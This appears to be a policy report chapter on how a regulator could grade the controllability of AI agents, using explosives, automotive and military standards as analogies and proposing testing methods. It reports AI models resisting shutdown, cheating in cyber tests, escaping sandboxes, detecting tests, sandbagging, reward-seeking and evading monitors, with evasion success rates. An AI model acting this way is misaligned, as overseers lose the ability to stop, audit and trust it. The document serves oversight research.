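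### Ammonium nitrate, on the edge of the class

These rules apply only to what the law classes as explosives. Ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser and an ingredient of mining explosives, usually falls outside them. If it contains no more than 0.2% combustible material, the transport rules normally class it as an oxidiser, a substance that makes other things burn more fiercely. A warehouse can then hold thousands of tonnes without the separation distances required for explosives.

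This makes sense because pure ammonium nitrate is hard to set off, and farmers could hardly use it if every barn needed an explosives licence. But a large pile can detonate if a fire heats it strongly, especially if it is confined or mixed with fuel. In April 2013, fire broke out at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, which kept ammonium nitrate in wooden bins inside a wooden building. The explosion killed 15 people, most of them emergency responders. In August 2020, about 2,750 tonnes exploded in the port of Beirut, killing more than 200 people. Officials had taken it off a ship and left it in a warehouse for six years.

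If the Beirut warehouse had held 2,750 tonnes of 1.1 explosives, the formula with K = 22.2 would have required about 3.1 kilometres to the nearest house. People lived less than a kilometre away. The formula overstates the danger here, since ammonium nitrate is weaker than TNT and may not all detonate, but even a tenth of the quantity would have required more than a kilometre.

The product in both stores could have been in the correct transport class. That class describes a clean product in its transport packaging, but a warehouse fire can melt the product, confine it and mix it with burning wood or plastic. More testing of the clean product wouldn't have revealed the danger. The United Nations' *Amendments to the third revised edition of the Recommendations* (2003) added a series of tests for ammonium nitrate emulsions, which mining companies turn into explosives on site. These tests made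 part of the boundary between explosives and oxidisers more reliable. They include a thermal stability test and one that exposes the emulsion to the shock of a nearby explosion. An emulsion that passes them all can travel as an oxidiser.

Another remedy is to let quantity trigger duties even when the class does not. The EU's rules on major accidents apply to any site with at least 350 tonnes of the purer grades of ammonium nitrate, although these are classed as oxidisers rather than explosives. An AI law that exempted systems below a minimum level of hazard could also count copies. One agent that can send a few emails may deserve no attention from the authority, but an operator who runs a million copies of it probably does.

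## Turning controllability into criteria a regulator can apply

No single measurement shows how well people control an AI agent, so a regulator has to break controllability into parts that an inspector can observe, then grade each part and combine the grades into a class.

An invented system, called the example agent, illustrates the difficulties. It is a general-purpose coding agent that works unattended for days, holds credentials for its owner's cloud account and can start copies of itself. A software firm uses it to maintain a payroll service for several hundred employers, and about twenty copies usually run at once.

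### Six parts that an inspector can observe

*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) describes human controllability as the ability to direct, oversee, intervene in and override what a system does. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026), a study of coding agents inside AI companies, adds reversal and a time limit. It counts control as lost when people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt an agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. Together, these definitions suggest that controllability has six parts.

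The most basic criterion is whether the system follows instructions within their limits. An inspector could ask the example agent to fix a fault in the payslips without changing the tax tables, and then set a second task, under the same limit, that it can't finish without changing them. The second task is more informative because the limit conflicts with finishing it. The inspector should rely on the record of what changed in the files, since the agent's own summary may be wrong.

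Accepting correction means adopting a new instruction that conflicts with the current one. To test this, the inspector changes the task halfway through and then examines the later work, including the work of copies that were already running. The inspector examines the work because an agent can acknowledge the new instruction and still follow a plan it saved earlier.

A regulator can measure stopping on command by the time between the order to stop and the last action by any copy of the system. Some drills should take place with the network link cut. ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification, defines an "out of control state" as one in which a system cannot receive or carry out feasible instructions, and lists interrupted communication among the causes. The operator must also show who may give the order to stop. Carlucci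 and colleagues reconstructed a typical AI developer's controls from public documents, which identified someone with the authority to expand an agent's deployment but nobody with the authority to pause or restrict it. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) lists requirements that an inspector can check directly, such as the presence of an operator with relevant credentials and an override that works at any time.

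Evidence that a system stays within its permissions starts with a list of everything its credentials give it access to and a log of the attempts that other systems refused. It also matters whether the limits are set somewhere the system can't change them. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), an organisation can enforce its restrictions on that coding agent against an unwilling user only on a computer that the user doesn't administer. An inspector should check whether the example agent can change its own limits, since it may have administrator rights on its own servers.

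Overseers also have to understand what the system is doing. ISO/IEC sets two conditions for controllability. The system must show its state to whoever controls it, and it must accept and carry out their instructions. Stored logs are weak evidence that overseers understand the system, because the logs may go unread. A better test is to plant a fault and see whether the overseers find it in time. Carlucci and colleagues question whether a monitoring delay of 30 minutes is short enough, given how quickly agents act. If each of the example agent's twenty copies takes one action every ten seconds, together they take 3,600 actions in 30 minutes.

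The last part is recoverability, which the operator can demonstrate by restoring its data and software from backups. But some actions can't be undone this way. A payroll firm can restore a damaged payslip template in minutes, while recovering 40,000 wrong payments could take months. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* gives the examples of sending a message, publishing a file and pushing code to a shared store. It explains that the agent's controls block these actions until they are approved, because monitoring would detect them too late. The operator should therefore also list its agent's irreversible actions and show that each one requires approval.

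Regulators would have few established scales to copy. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that researchers had paid little attention to scoring human oversight.

### How car engineers grade control

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, already grades controllability. It defines controllability as the ability of the people involved to avoid a specified harm by reacting in time. The grades are C0 (controllable in general), C1 (simply controllable), C2 (normally controllable) and C3 (difficult to control or uncontrollable).

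Engineers combine this grade with two others. Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, which covers fatal injuries and those that people may not survive. Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and reflects how likely the car is to be in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. The result is either "quality management" (QM), for which ordinary good practice is enough, or a level from A to D, with D the strictest. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, reproduces the full table in a study of automated lane centring. For S3, the results are:

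| Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 (very low) | QM | QM | A |
| E2 (low) | QM | A | B |
| E3 (medium) | A | B | C |
| E4 (high) | B | C | D |

The full table can be reproduced by adding the numbers after S, E and C. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. One step of better control therefore has the same effect on the rating as one step of lower severity.

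The level applies to a hazardous event, not to the car. NHTSA's analysts considered what happens if lane centring suddenly cuts out in a car whose driver is supposed to supervise the system. They rated this hazard B with an attentive driver and D with an inattentive one, although the equipment was the same. They included the inattentive driver because of reports that people misuse such systems. One study had found that a distracted driver begins to steer about 0.7 seconds after a warning, but others suggested that the driver's attention takes about ten seconds to return to the road.

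A good control grade can also cause a deadly hazard to receive a low risk rating. In *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems*, Van Eikema Hommes (2016) gives the example of a car that leaves a motorway on a tight bend with adaptive cruise control switched on. The radar may fail to slow the car in time to avoid hitting the one ahead. The severity is S3, but with E2 and a control grade of C0 or C1, the scenario is rated only QM. Van Eikema Hommes found it unclear what evidence supported such a good control grade. Good evidence would require trials with a representative sample of drivers, but engineers usually assign the grade before the design is detailed enough for such trials. Without that evidence, the most cautious approach is to use severity alone, as the aviation software standard DO-178C does.

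Regulators could not simply apply the driver grades to AI agents. In *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) point out that the grades assume an attentive driver, so they don't directly fit cars that drive themselves. They propose extending controllability to cover the vehicle's own fallback systems and how predictable the vehicle is to other people. NHTSA's analysts found no clear guidance for such cars and gave them all C3. If a regulator did the same for unattended agents, an agent that its owner can halt in a second would get the same grade as one that nobody can halt.

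The overseers' task also differs from the driver's. A driver must react within seconds but has only one car to steer, whereas the example agent's overseers may be asleep when it goes wrong and must then find twenty copies of it. A capable agent might conceivably also look for a way around its overseers' controls, whereas a faulty lane-centring system doesn't try to get around the brake pedal.

### What the military and AI standards add

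The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard known as MIL-STD-882E, grades the authority of the software instead of the reactions of a person. It does so because engineers can't estimate from past records how likely a single software function is to fail. The standard has five software control categories:

- Category 1 software acts on its own, with no planned way for anyone or anything to detect a problem and step in.
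- Category 2 software also acts on its own, but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to step in. It also covers displays that require an operator to act immediately.
- Category 3 software issues commands that something or someone else must complete, and has independent backups. It also covers information for critical decisions if there are similar backups.
- Category 4 software informs an operator's decisions, but the operator doesn't have to act on it to avoid an accident.
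- Category 5 software has no effect on safety.

Engineers look up the category and the severity of the worst accident in a table to find how much analysis and testing is required. As Tran, Tran and Tran (2022) explain in *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems*, software with more autonomy needs more work to assure its reliability.

Unlike the car table, this one doesn't add ratings together. If an accident could be catastrophic, Category 2 software needs the same work as Category 1, and the requirements become lighter only from Category 3. For AI agents, an equivalent rule would mean that when the stakes are highest, requiring approval for each command can reduce the duties, but adding a monitor doesn't. Van Eikema Hommes warns against assuming that partial autonomy is safer than full autonomy, because pilots have caused dangerous situations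 when confused about what the automation was doing.

The military standard also sets a consequence for missing evidence. If a project skips the work for the most critical software, its manager must record the risk as high and then either pay for the work or seek formal acceptance of the risk.

The ISO/IEC specification mostly provides vocabulary that an inspector can use. A control point is a part of the interface where someone can apply control, such as a switch. For the example agent, the control points include the screen where engineers type orders and the page where they revoke its credentials, and an inspector can test each one. The specification also classifies uncertain states as unsafe, so a firm that doesn't know whether a copy has stopped would have to treat the situation as unsafe. But it allows the controller to be another machine, so a law about control by people would have to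 require that people can overrule that machine.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when they are trusting it too much, and interpret, disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence and Technical Standardisation* (2024) groups such requirements under understanding, monitoring and intervention.

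Article 14 requires the measures to suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context, so it requires more of some systems than of others. But it has no grades, and it does not limit how long the stop button may take or how often it may fail. Two providers could therefore both claim to comply when one needs a second to stop its system and the other an hour. The article would probably not apply to the example agent while it maintains payroll code, because that is not a high-risk use, but it would apply if the firm had the agent rank job applicants.

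A controllability law could take its list of abilities from Article 14 and add the measurements that Article 14 lacks. Manufacturers would then not have to design for two ideas of oversight.

### Model, deployed system or operator

The law also has to define what it classifies. Classifying the model would take the least work, because the authority could test it once, but the authority could not grade all six parts of controllability that way. Following instructions and accepting correction depend largely on how the developer trains the model, so training a model to accept correction benefits every customer. The other four parts depend on the deployment.

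The case for classifying the operator is stronger, because its staff have to stop the agent. A firm with nobody on duty at night has the same weakness with every agent it runs. Carlucci and colleagues found hazards that tests of a model may miss, such as slow intervention and safeguards that gradually weaken through everyday shortcuts. But a careful operator may still run one agent that it can't stop. If a regulator gave the whole firm a single class, it would either overlook that agent or impose strict duties on all the others.

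Regulators should classify the deployed system, much as explosives are classified as packaged, because an inspector can observe all six parts together only in that system. The Department of Defense likewise wants engineers to reconsider a control category when older software becomes part of a larger system.

The authority can still reuse evidence. It could accept one set of tests for every deployment of the same model version, and one inspection of an operator's night shift for all of that operator's agents. The law must also define what counts as one system. The example agent's copies share credentials and can start one another, so they should count as one system, just as explosives sheds too close together count as one store.

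### Adding scores or taking the worst

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores agents from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, reversibility and data sensitivity. A single 3 puts an agent in the top tier. The paper's typical decision-support system averages only 1.42, but it belongs in the top tier because it may handle regulated data. The framework also compares the average score with a threshold of 1.5, but this never decides the tier, because an agent reaches the lowest tier only if every score is 1.

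Liu and colleagues argue that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one. The drawback is that this rule pushes systems into the higher tiers. Of their seven typical agents, four are in the top tier and none is in the lowest. Even a tool that only suggests code while a programmer types is in the middle tier. They expect any coding assistant with access to cloud or production systems to be in the top tier, so the example agent would be there too, however well its owner controls it.

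### An illustrative scheme

The four-class scheme below is the author's illustration, and no authority has adopted or tested it. In Class 1, the operator keeps a record of the system and the authority checks a random sample. Class 2 adds registration and yearly drills. Class 3 systems need a licence before deployment, and Class 4 systems may run only in a closed test environment.

The authority would set a standard for each of the six parts, such as a maximum time for stopping, and inspectors would grade the system against it:

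- Grade 1: the system meets the standard in every test.
- Grade 2: it meets the standard in normal operation but not in some tests with faults or unusual conditions.
- Grade 3: control works only partly or too late, even in normal operation.
- Grade 4: control doesn't work, or the operator can't show that it does.

Suppose that an inspection of the example agent produces these results:

| Part | Finding | Grade |
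|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | The agent kept to its limits in every task | 1 |
| Accepting correction | It adopts new instructions only after finishing its current task, which can take a day | 3 |
| Stopping | Each copy restarts any other that goes silent, and the firm never managed to stop them all | 4 |
| Staying within permissions | It normally does, but in one test it used a password that it had found in a file | 2 |
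| Being understandable | Overseers found planted faults in normal runs but missed some when all twenty copies were busy | 2 |
| Recoverability | The firm restored its data, except in a test where the agent had deleted the backups | 2 |

The restarting is an ordinary feature that engineers add so that one crash doesn't interrupt the work. It requires no hostile intent from the agent.

The agent's grades add up to 14. If the class depends on this sum, and totals of 6 to 9 give Class 1, 10 to 15 Class 2, 16 to 21 Class 3 and anything higher Class 4, the agent is in Class 2. Under a weakest-link rule, the class equals the worst grade, so the agent is in Class 4.

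The third method is a table of controllability against severity. It uses the worst of the six grades as the single grade for controllability. Severity is the worst harm the deployment might plausibly cause: minor (an annoyance), limited (harm to one firm or a few people), serious (harm to many firms or people) or catastrophic (many deaths or a national emergency).

| Worst control grade | Minor | Limited | Serious | Catastrophic |
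|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Class 1 | Class 1 | Class 1 | Class 2 |
| 2 | Class 1 | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
| 3 | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 2 | Class 4 |
| 4 | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |

The example agent could leave thousands of people unpaid, which is serious harm, so the two-way table puts it in Class 3. The next table adds three invented systems from earlier sections: the isolated proof checker, the wholesaler's purchasing bot, and the joke program whose author lost the password. The grades are listed in the same order as the six parts above.

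| System | Grades | Severity | Sum | Weakest link | Two-way table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example agent | 1, 3, 4, 2, 2, 2 | Serious | Class 2 | Class 4 | Class 3 |
| Proof checker | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 1 | Limited | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 1 |
| Purchasing bot | 2, 4, 4, 3, 3, 3 | Limited | Class 3 | Class 4 | Class 2 |
| Joke program | 1, 4, 4, 1, 1, 4 | Minor | Class 2 | Class 4 | Class 1 |

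Adding the grades produces the least sensible results. The joke program has a worse total than the example agent, 15 against 14. The agent also stays in a fairly light class although nobody can stop it, because its good grades elsewhere offset its bad stopping grade. If the firm removed the restart feature, the stopping grade would improve to 1 and the total would fall to 11, but the class wouldn't change, so the firm would have no legal reason to make the most important repair.

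The weakest-link rule does reward that repair by moving the agent to Class 3, but it would also confine the joke program to a test environment. The two-way table avoids this, and under it the repair would move the example agent from Class 3 to Class 2. If an electricity company used the unrepaired agent to run a national grid, the table would put it in Class 4.

The two-way table is therefore the best of the three methods, though it has two weaknesses. One mistaken grade can change the class, because only the worst grade counts. Somebody also has to judge the worst plausible harm, which an operator will tend to understate.

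### Criteria that can survive in court

An operator may challenge its classification by arguing that the criterion is too vague to be lawful. American courts strike down criminal laws that don't give ordinary people fair notice of what they forbid, or that invite arbitrary enforcement. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people whose earlier crimes had involved a "serious potential risk" of injury. Judges had to estimate the risk in an imagined ordinary case of each crime, and they had repeatedly disagreed about how to do it. The Court did not object to laws that apply a risk standard to a person's actual conduct. Courts also tolerate more vagueness in civil rules for businesses, which can ask the regulator for guidance.

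A class is easier to defend in court when it is assigned to a specific deployed system rather than to a type of system. An inspector can prove that the example agent kept running during a drill in March, but would struggle to prove how controllable a typical coding agent is.

Terms such as "meaningful oversight" and "prompt" set no measurable threshold, so the operator can't know in advance whether it complies. Other criteria depend on facts that nobody recorded. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill's definition of loss of control, which Stix and colleagues quote, includes a system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators". If the designers never wrote down the intended scope, a court has to reconstruct it from their testimony after something has gone wrong.

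A stopping criterion is easier to apply if it specifies a test. Instead of requiring that "the operator can promptly stop the system", it could require a named employee to end every running copy within 60 seconds of the order in each of ten unannounced drills, three of them with the main network link cut. The clock stops at the last action that any copy takes on another system. The 60-second limit is arbitrary, as is the 3.5-tonne limit for vans, but the operator and the inspector can agree on whether a drill met the requirement.

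Understandability is harder to express in numbers, and a detailed rubric doesn't guarantee consistent grades. Liu and colleagues' rubric gives the top score for action authority to agents with "full transaction execution authority", but they give their example of a transaction agent, which makes purchases and payments, the lowest score, described as "read-only or advisory". The top score would move it from the middle tier to the highest. They acknowledge that scoring is subjective, and Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to identify different hazards from the same documents.

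Before the law takes effect, an authority could look for such disagreements by having several inspectors separately grade the same twenty case files. It could then rewrite any criterion on which they often differ and publish the agreed cases as guidance. SAE's *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2023) gives carmakers similar guidance, with a method and example results for collision hazards caused by faults in systems that control a vehicle's motion.

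## Testing whether an AI system stays under control

Even if the example agent's owner passes all ten stop drills suggested in the previous section, the stop procedure may still be unreliable. A procedure that fails one time in four would pass all ten about 6% of the time. Tests of the agent's behaviour have a further weakness, because the model may detect that it is being tested.

### A test programme for the example agent

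Five tests cover the parts of controllability that depend most on how the agent behaves.

| Test | What the inspector does | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Stop command | Orders a stop at an unannounced moment during a task | Any copy acts on another system after 60 seconds |
| Conflicting instructions | Forbids changes to the tax tables, then asks for one from an account without the authority to lift the ban | The agent makes the change |
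| Forbidden resource | Leaves an administrator's password where the agent will find it, and sets a task that the password would make easier | The agent tries the password |
| Long run | Leaves the agent to work for five days, then repeats the first three tests | The agent fails a test that it passed on the first day |
| Update | Repeats the programme after any change to the model, tools or permissions | Any result is worse than before |

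The inspector should issue some stop orders just before the agent finishes a task, when stopping conflicts most with finishing. The inspector should also test both telling the agent to stop and revoking its credentials and halting its servers, which should work whether or not the agent cooperates. A firm whose agent always stops when told may never have found out whether the second method works.

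Long runs can reveal failures that short ones miss. An agent that works for days produces a longer record than its model can process at once, so it typically replaces the older parts with a summary. If the summary leaves out the rule about the tax tables, the agent may start breaking that rule. After an update, the inspector should repeat some scenarios exactly, so that the results are comparable, and add new ones in case the developer has trained the model on the old ones.

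The tests can themselves do harm. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research organisation, gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's scope in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The same month, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests until it had restricted internet access and added live monitoring, as it explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A testing authority would need similar safeguards.

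### Shutdown and permission tests so far

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), of the non-profit Palisade Research, tested shutdown directly in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*. They gave models simple maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down the computer. Several leading models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the shutdown mechanism to finish the problems, even when instructed not to. In some versions of the test, models interfered in up to 97% of runs.

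The wording of the instructions made a large difference. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that the models had faced an ambiguous choice between finishing the problems and allowing the shutdown. When they told models explicitly that the shutdown took priority, the interference disappeared in their tests. This makes the original result less worrying, but it doesn't help the owner of the example payroll agent much, because an engineer who has to stop the agent at night may not have written down an order of priorities beforehand. The inspector should therefore test vague instructions as well as clear ones.

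The more detailed results for the models of 2026 concern permissions. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* analyses cybersecurity tests in which models had to find a hidden string of characters without leaving a defined scope or breaking the rules. Every model AISI checked sometimes tried to cheat, for example by searching for the solution online. One test was impossible to solve because of a configuration mistake, and the model became so persistent that it ran code on an outside service in an attempt to reach AISI's testing equipment. An inspector would deliberately set this kind of task, which the agent can't finish within its limits.

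More capable models did not cheat more often, which AISI attributes to differences in training. Asking the models about their conduct was unreliable, because they didn't always admit their attempts to cheat and described them as wrong less than half the time. AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some cases.

Anthropic's Siren test is closer to what a licensing authority would need, because its tasks are routine. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how testers put an agent in a deliberately insecure sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agent can reach. Something outside the sandbox would help the agent finish its task, but nobody tells or authorises it to leave. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) reports that the test uses 26 kinds of sandbox and more than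 1,700 scenarios.

In Anthropic's weakened-sandbox test, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). 杨 reports that the newest models still reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of the Siren scenarios, but used what they found without reasonable justification in only 0.6% to 1.6%. Mythos 5 did so in 25.8%. An inspector should record all three measures, because an owner who has set a limit will want to know about every attempt to get past it.

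Siren measures whether models leave a sandbox when nobody has asked them to. AISI has measured how well they do it when a tester asks, and 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports the results. In the weakest simulated sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version without its usual safeguards. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. An authority needs both kinds of test, the first to help it judge whether an agent will respect its permissions and the second to help it judge whether the containment would hold if the agent didn't.

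### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians commonly set the upper bound on the failure rate at the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/*n* when *n* is large. If the true failure rate were any higher, the tests would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

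| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 260,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |

Three of the ten stop drills take place with the main network link cut, and for those three alone the bound is 63%. But a firm could run 1,000 automated one-minute stop drills on a test copy of its system in about 17 hours. Long runs take far more time, since 1,000 five-day runs would take 50 days even with 100 running at once.

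Some industries demand much lower failure rates. In aviation, a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours of operation, according to *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026). Showing this by testing alone would require three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years for a single copy of a system. A developer running a million copies could accumulate those hours in about four months, but after each update it would be unclear whether the earlier hours still counted. Aviation engineers also rely on tracing every software requirement from design to test, which isn't possible with a neural network.

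Levy and Perl want the authority to set the acceptable failure rate publicly before anyone measures it, because the choice is a value judgement rather than a technical one. Fixing the number of trials in advance also matters. If the true failure rate is 0.3%, a series of 1,000 trials has a 5% chance of producing no failures. But a developer that can run the series 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one with no failures. Dugway similarly retested its anthrax until the samples passed.

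The formula also assumes that trials are independent, which they aren't in most tests of AI. Suppose that 1,000 trials consist of 50 scenarios, each run 20 times. If the agent always does the same thing in a given scenario, the repeats add no information, so the bound is about 6% instead of 0.3%. Siren has the same problem. When Anthropic combined several safeguards, the rate of unjustified use fell to zero for five models. Assuming each model faced all 1,700 scenarios, the bound is somewhere between about 0.2%, if the scenarios were independent, and about 11%, if all scenarios in the same kind of sandbox had the same outcome.

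Failures in use can cluster as well. All copies of the example agent run on the same model, so a flaw that appears only when a tax rate changes could affect every copy on the same day. An owner who expects three failures per thousand tasks might have none for months and then hundreds in an afternoon.

Even many independent trials measure a system's behavior only under the conditions tested. According to research that Levy and Perl cite, language models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests in 5% to 20% of cases after small changes in formatting. An inspector who writes tidy instructions may therefore get different results from an engineer who types half a sentence on a phone. Test conditions can also make a system look worse than it would in real use, as with Siren, where the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic builds into its products.

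### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, being tested. In one of AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an evaluation, as 凤凰网 reports, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluators were reading its reasoning. AISI's summary, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. OpenAI has found that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

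A model may consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it, and neither necessarily changes what it does. In the worst case, the model would behave perfectly whenever it suspected a test. If it suspected one in 96% of runs, only 40 of 1,000 clean trials would be evidence of its behaviour in ordinary use, and the upper bound would rise from 0.3% to about 7%.

An authority needs to know how much a system's behaviour changes when it detects a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls consistent behaviour "evaluation invariance" and criticises Anthropic for reporting too little about it. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2, and 36% for Opus 5.5, signals inside the model linked test awareness to a concrete choice. But Anthropic gave little indication of how much the awareness affected those choices,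 or whether it made the model behave better or worse. The criticism seems fair, because a model that detects every test and behaves the same regardless would be easier to classify than one that detects a tenth of them and changes its behaviour each time.

A model can also behave worse when it suspects a test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the AISI incident in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend that testers count such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. An authority should follow this advice, because a model that mistakes a live network for a simulated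 one is hard to control whatever its reasons.

Newer models have behaved better than Mythos 5, but nobody has established why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or test awareness explains the improvement. The same uncertainty applies to the fall from 39% to 3.1%, because Mythos 5.2's outputs also expressed suspicion of being tested more often than those of other recent Claude models. However, the newest models still reached outside the sandbox in at least a fifth of scenarios. This is some evidence that the improvement is not purely a performance for the testers, since a model that was only performing would presumably have avoided doing so at all.

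Training can encourage models to do what a grader will reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader was said to want. A classification test also grades the model, so a model trained this way might work out what the inspector hopes to see and behave differently for its owner. The experiment covered only one run, which included no safety training, so the effect could be larger or smaller in products that have had such training.

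An agent could also mislead an inspector by deliberately underperforming, or sandbagging. If it hid its skill at escaping, its sandbox would look stronger than it is. According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), AISI reported in December 2025 that models could sometimes underperform when told to, but that there was no evidence yet of their attempting it spontaneously. This is only moderately reassuring, because successful sandbagging looks like a lack of skill. AISI has tried ten methods of detecting it. An inspector could check for it by training a copy of the model on a few examples of the task. A sudden large improvement suggests that the model was holding back, although training can also improve models that were not sandbagging.

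### Realistic tests and monitoring in use

The most obvious way to reduce test awareness is to make the test more realistic. The inspector could record a week of the payroll firm's work, change the names and salaries, and replay it with the original error messages and delays, since inconsistent tool responses can reveal that the agent is being tested. Running the same scenario in a realistic and an obviously artificial version would show how much the agent's behaviour depends on how real the scenario looks. The comparison can still miss an effect if the agent recognises both versions as tests.

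Stop drills avoid much of this problem when they take place in live service. If the owner halts the working agent at an unannounced time, the stop is real, so the agent has nothing artificial to notice. A planted password is still artificial, so the agent might recognize it as a test even if the inspector hides it well.

The illustrative scheme gives unproven control the worst grade, so weak evidence keeps a system in a stricter class. Realistic tests and live stop drills could reasonably support Class 1 or 2 for systems whose worst plausible harm is minor or limited. The payroll agent could do serious harm, so good test results could support a Class 3 licence, but it should not move to Class 2 until it has a record of monitored use.

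Monitoring a system in use provides much more evidence, and it comes from real conditions. Anthropic found no sandbagging by Mythos 5.1, but in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored inside the company, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks. Even a rate that low can mean frequent failures. The example agent's twenty copies take 172,800 actions a day if each acts every ten seconds. At one workaround per 10,000 actions, the firm would have about 17 a day.

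A monitor also catches only a fraction *d* of failures, so *n* tasks without an alarm give an upper bound of about 3/(*nd*) on the failure rate. Suppose the example agent completes 100,000 tasks without an alarm, and its monitor catches half the faults that inspectors plant. The bound is then 0.006%, or 60 failures in a million tasks, if the tasks are independent and real failures are as easy to catch as planted ones.

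The second condition is becoming harder to satisfy. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some properties monitors depend on are weakening faster than they had anticipated. One is models' need to write out their reasoning. According to 凤凰网, without writing out any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. OpenAI found that agents wrote less reasoning when it told them a monitor was watching. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

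Searches of old records can also miss incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth case. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. An authority shouldn't divide four by 481 million to get a failure rate, because many of those transcripts came from settings where such an incident could not have happened.

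Monitoring can't support a system's first classification, because the system is not yet in use. It is a good licence condition for Class 3, and after some months a clean record could justify a move to Class 2. The operator should have to keep planting faults during that time, so that the authority knows whether the monitor still detects them.

### Interpretability and formal proof

Interpretability researchers study the signals inside a model to find out what it represents and how it reaches its outputs, which can reveal things that its written reasoning leaves out. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that internal signals indicated it was aware at the time that these actions crossed a line. A tester with access to the signals can also try to weaken the ones associated with being tested and rerun the scenario. If the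 model then behaves worse, its earlier good behaviour depended at least partly on the test.

It is hard to know what interpretability tools miss. In the audit that cheema discusses, one AI system used these tools to investigate the transcripts and another scored the findings, so errors could enter at either step. A worrying signal is a good reason to investigate, but investigators might find none only because they didn't know where to look. An authority could therefore use interpretability findings to move a system to a stricter class, but never to a lighter one. Most of the evidence would also come from developers, because few outsiders have access to a leading model's internals.

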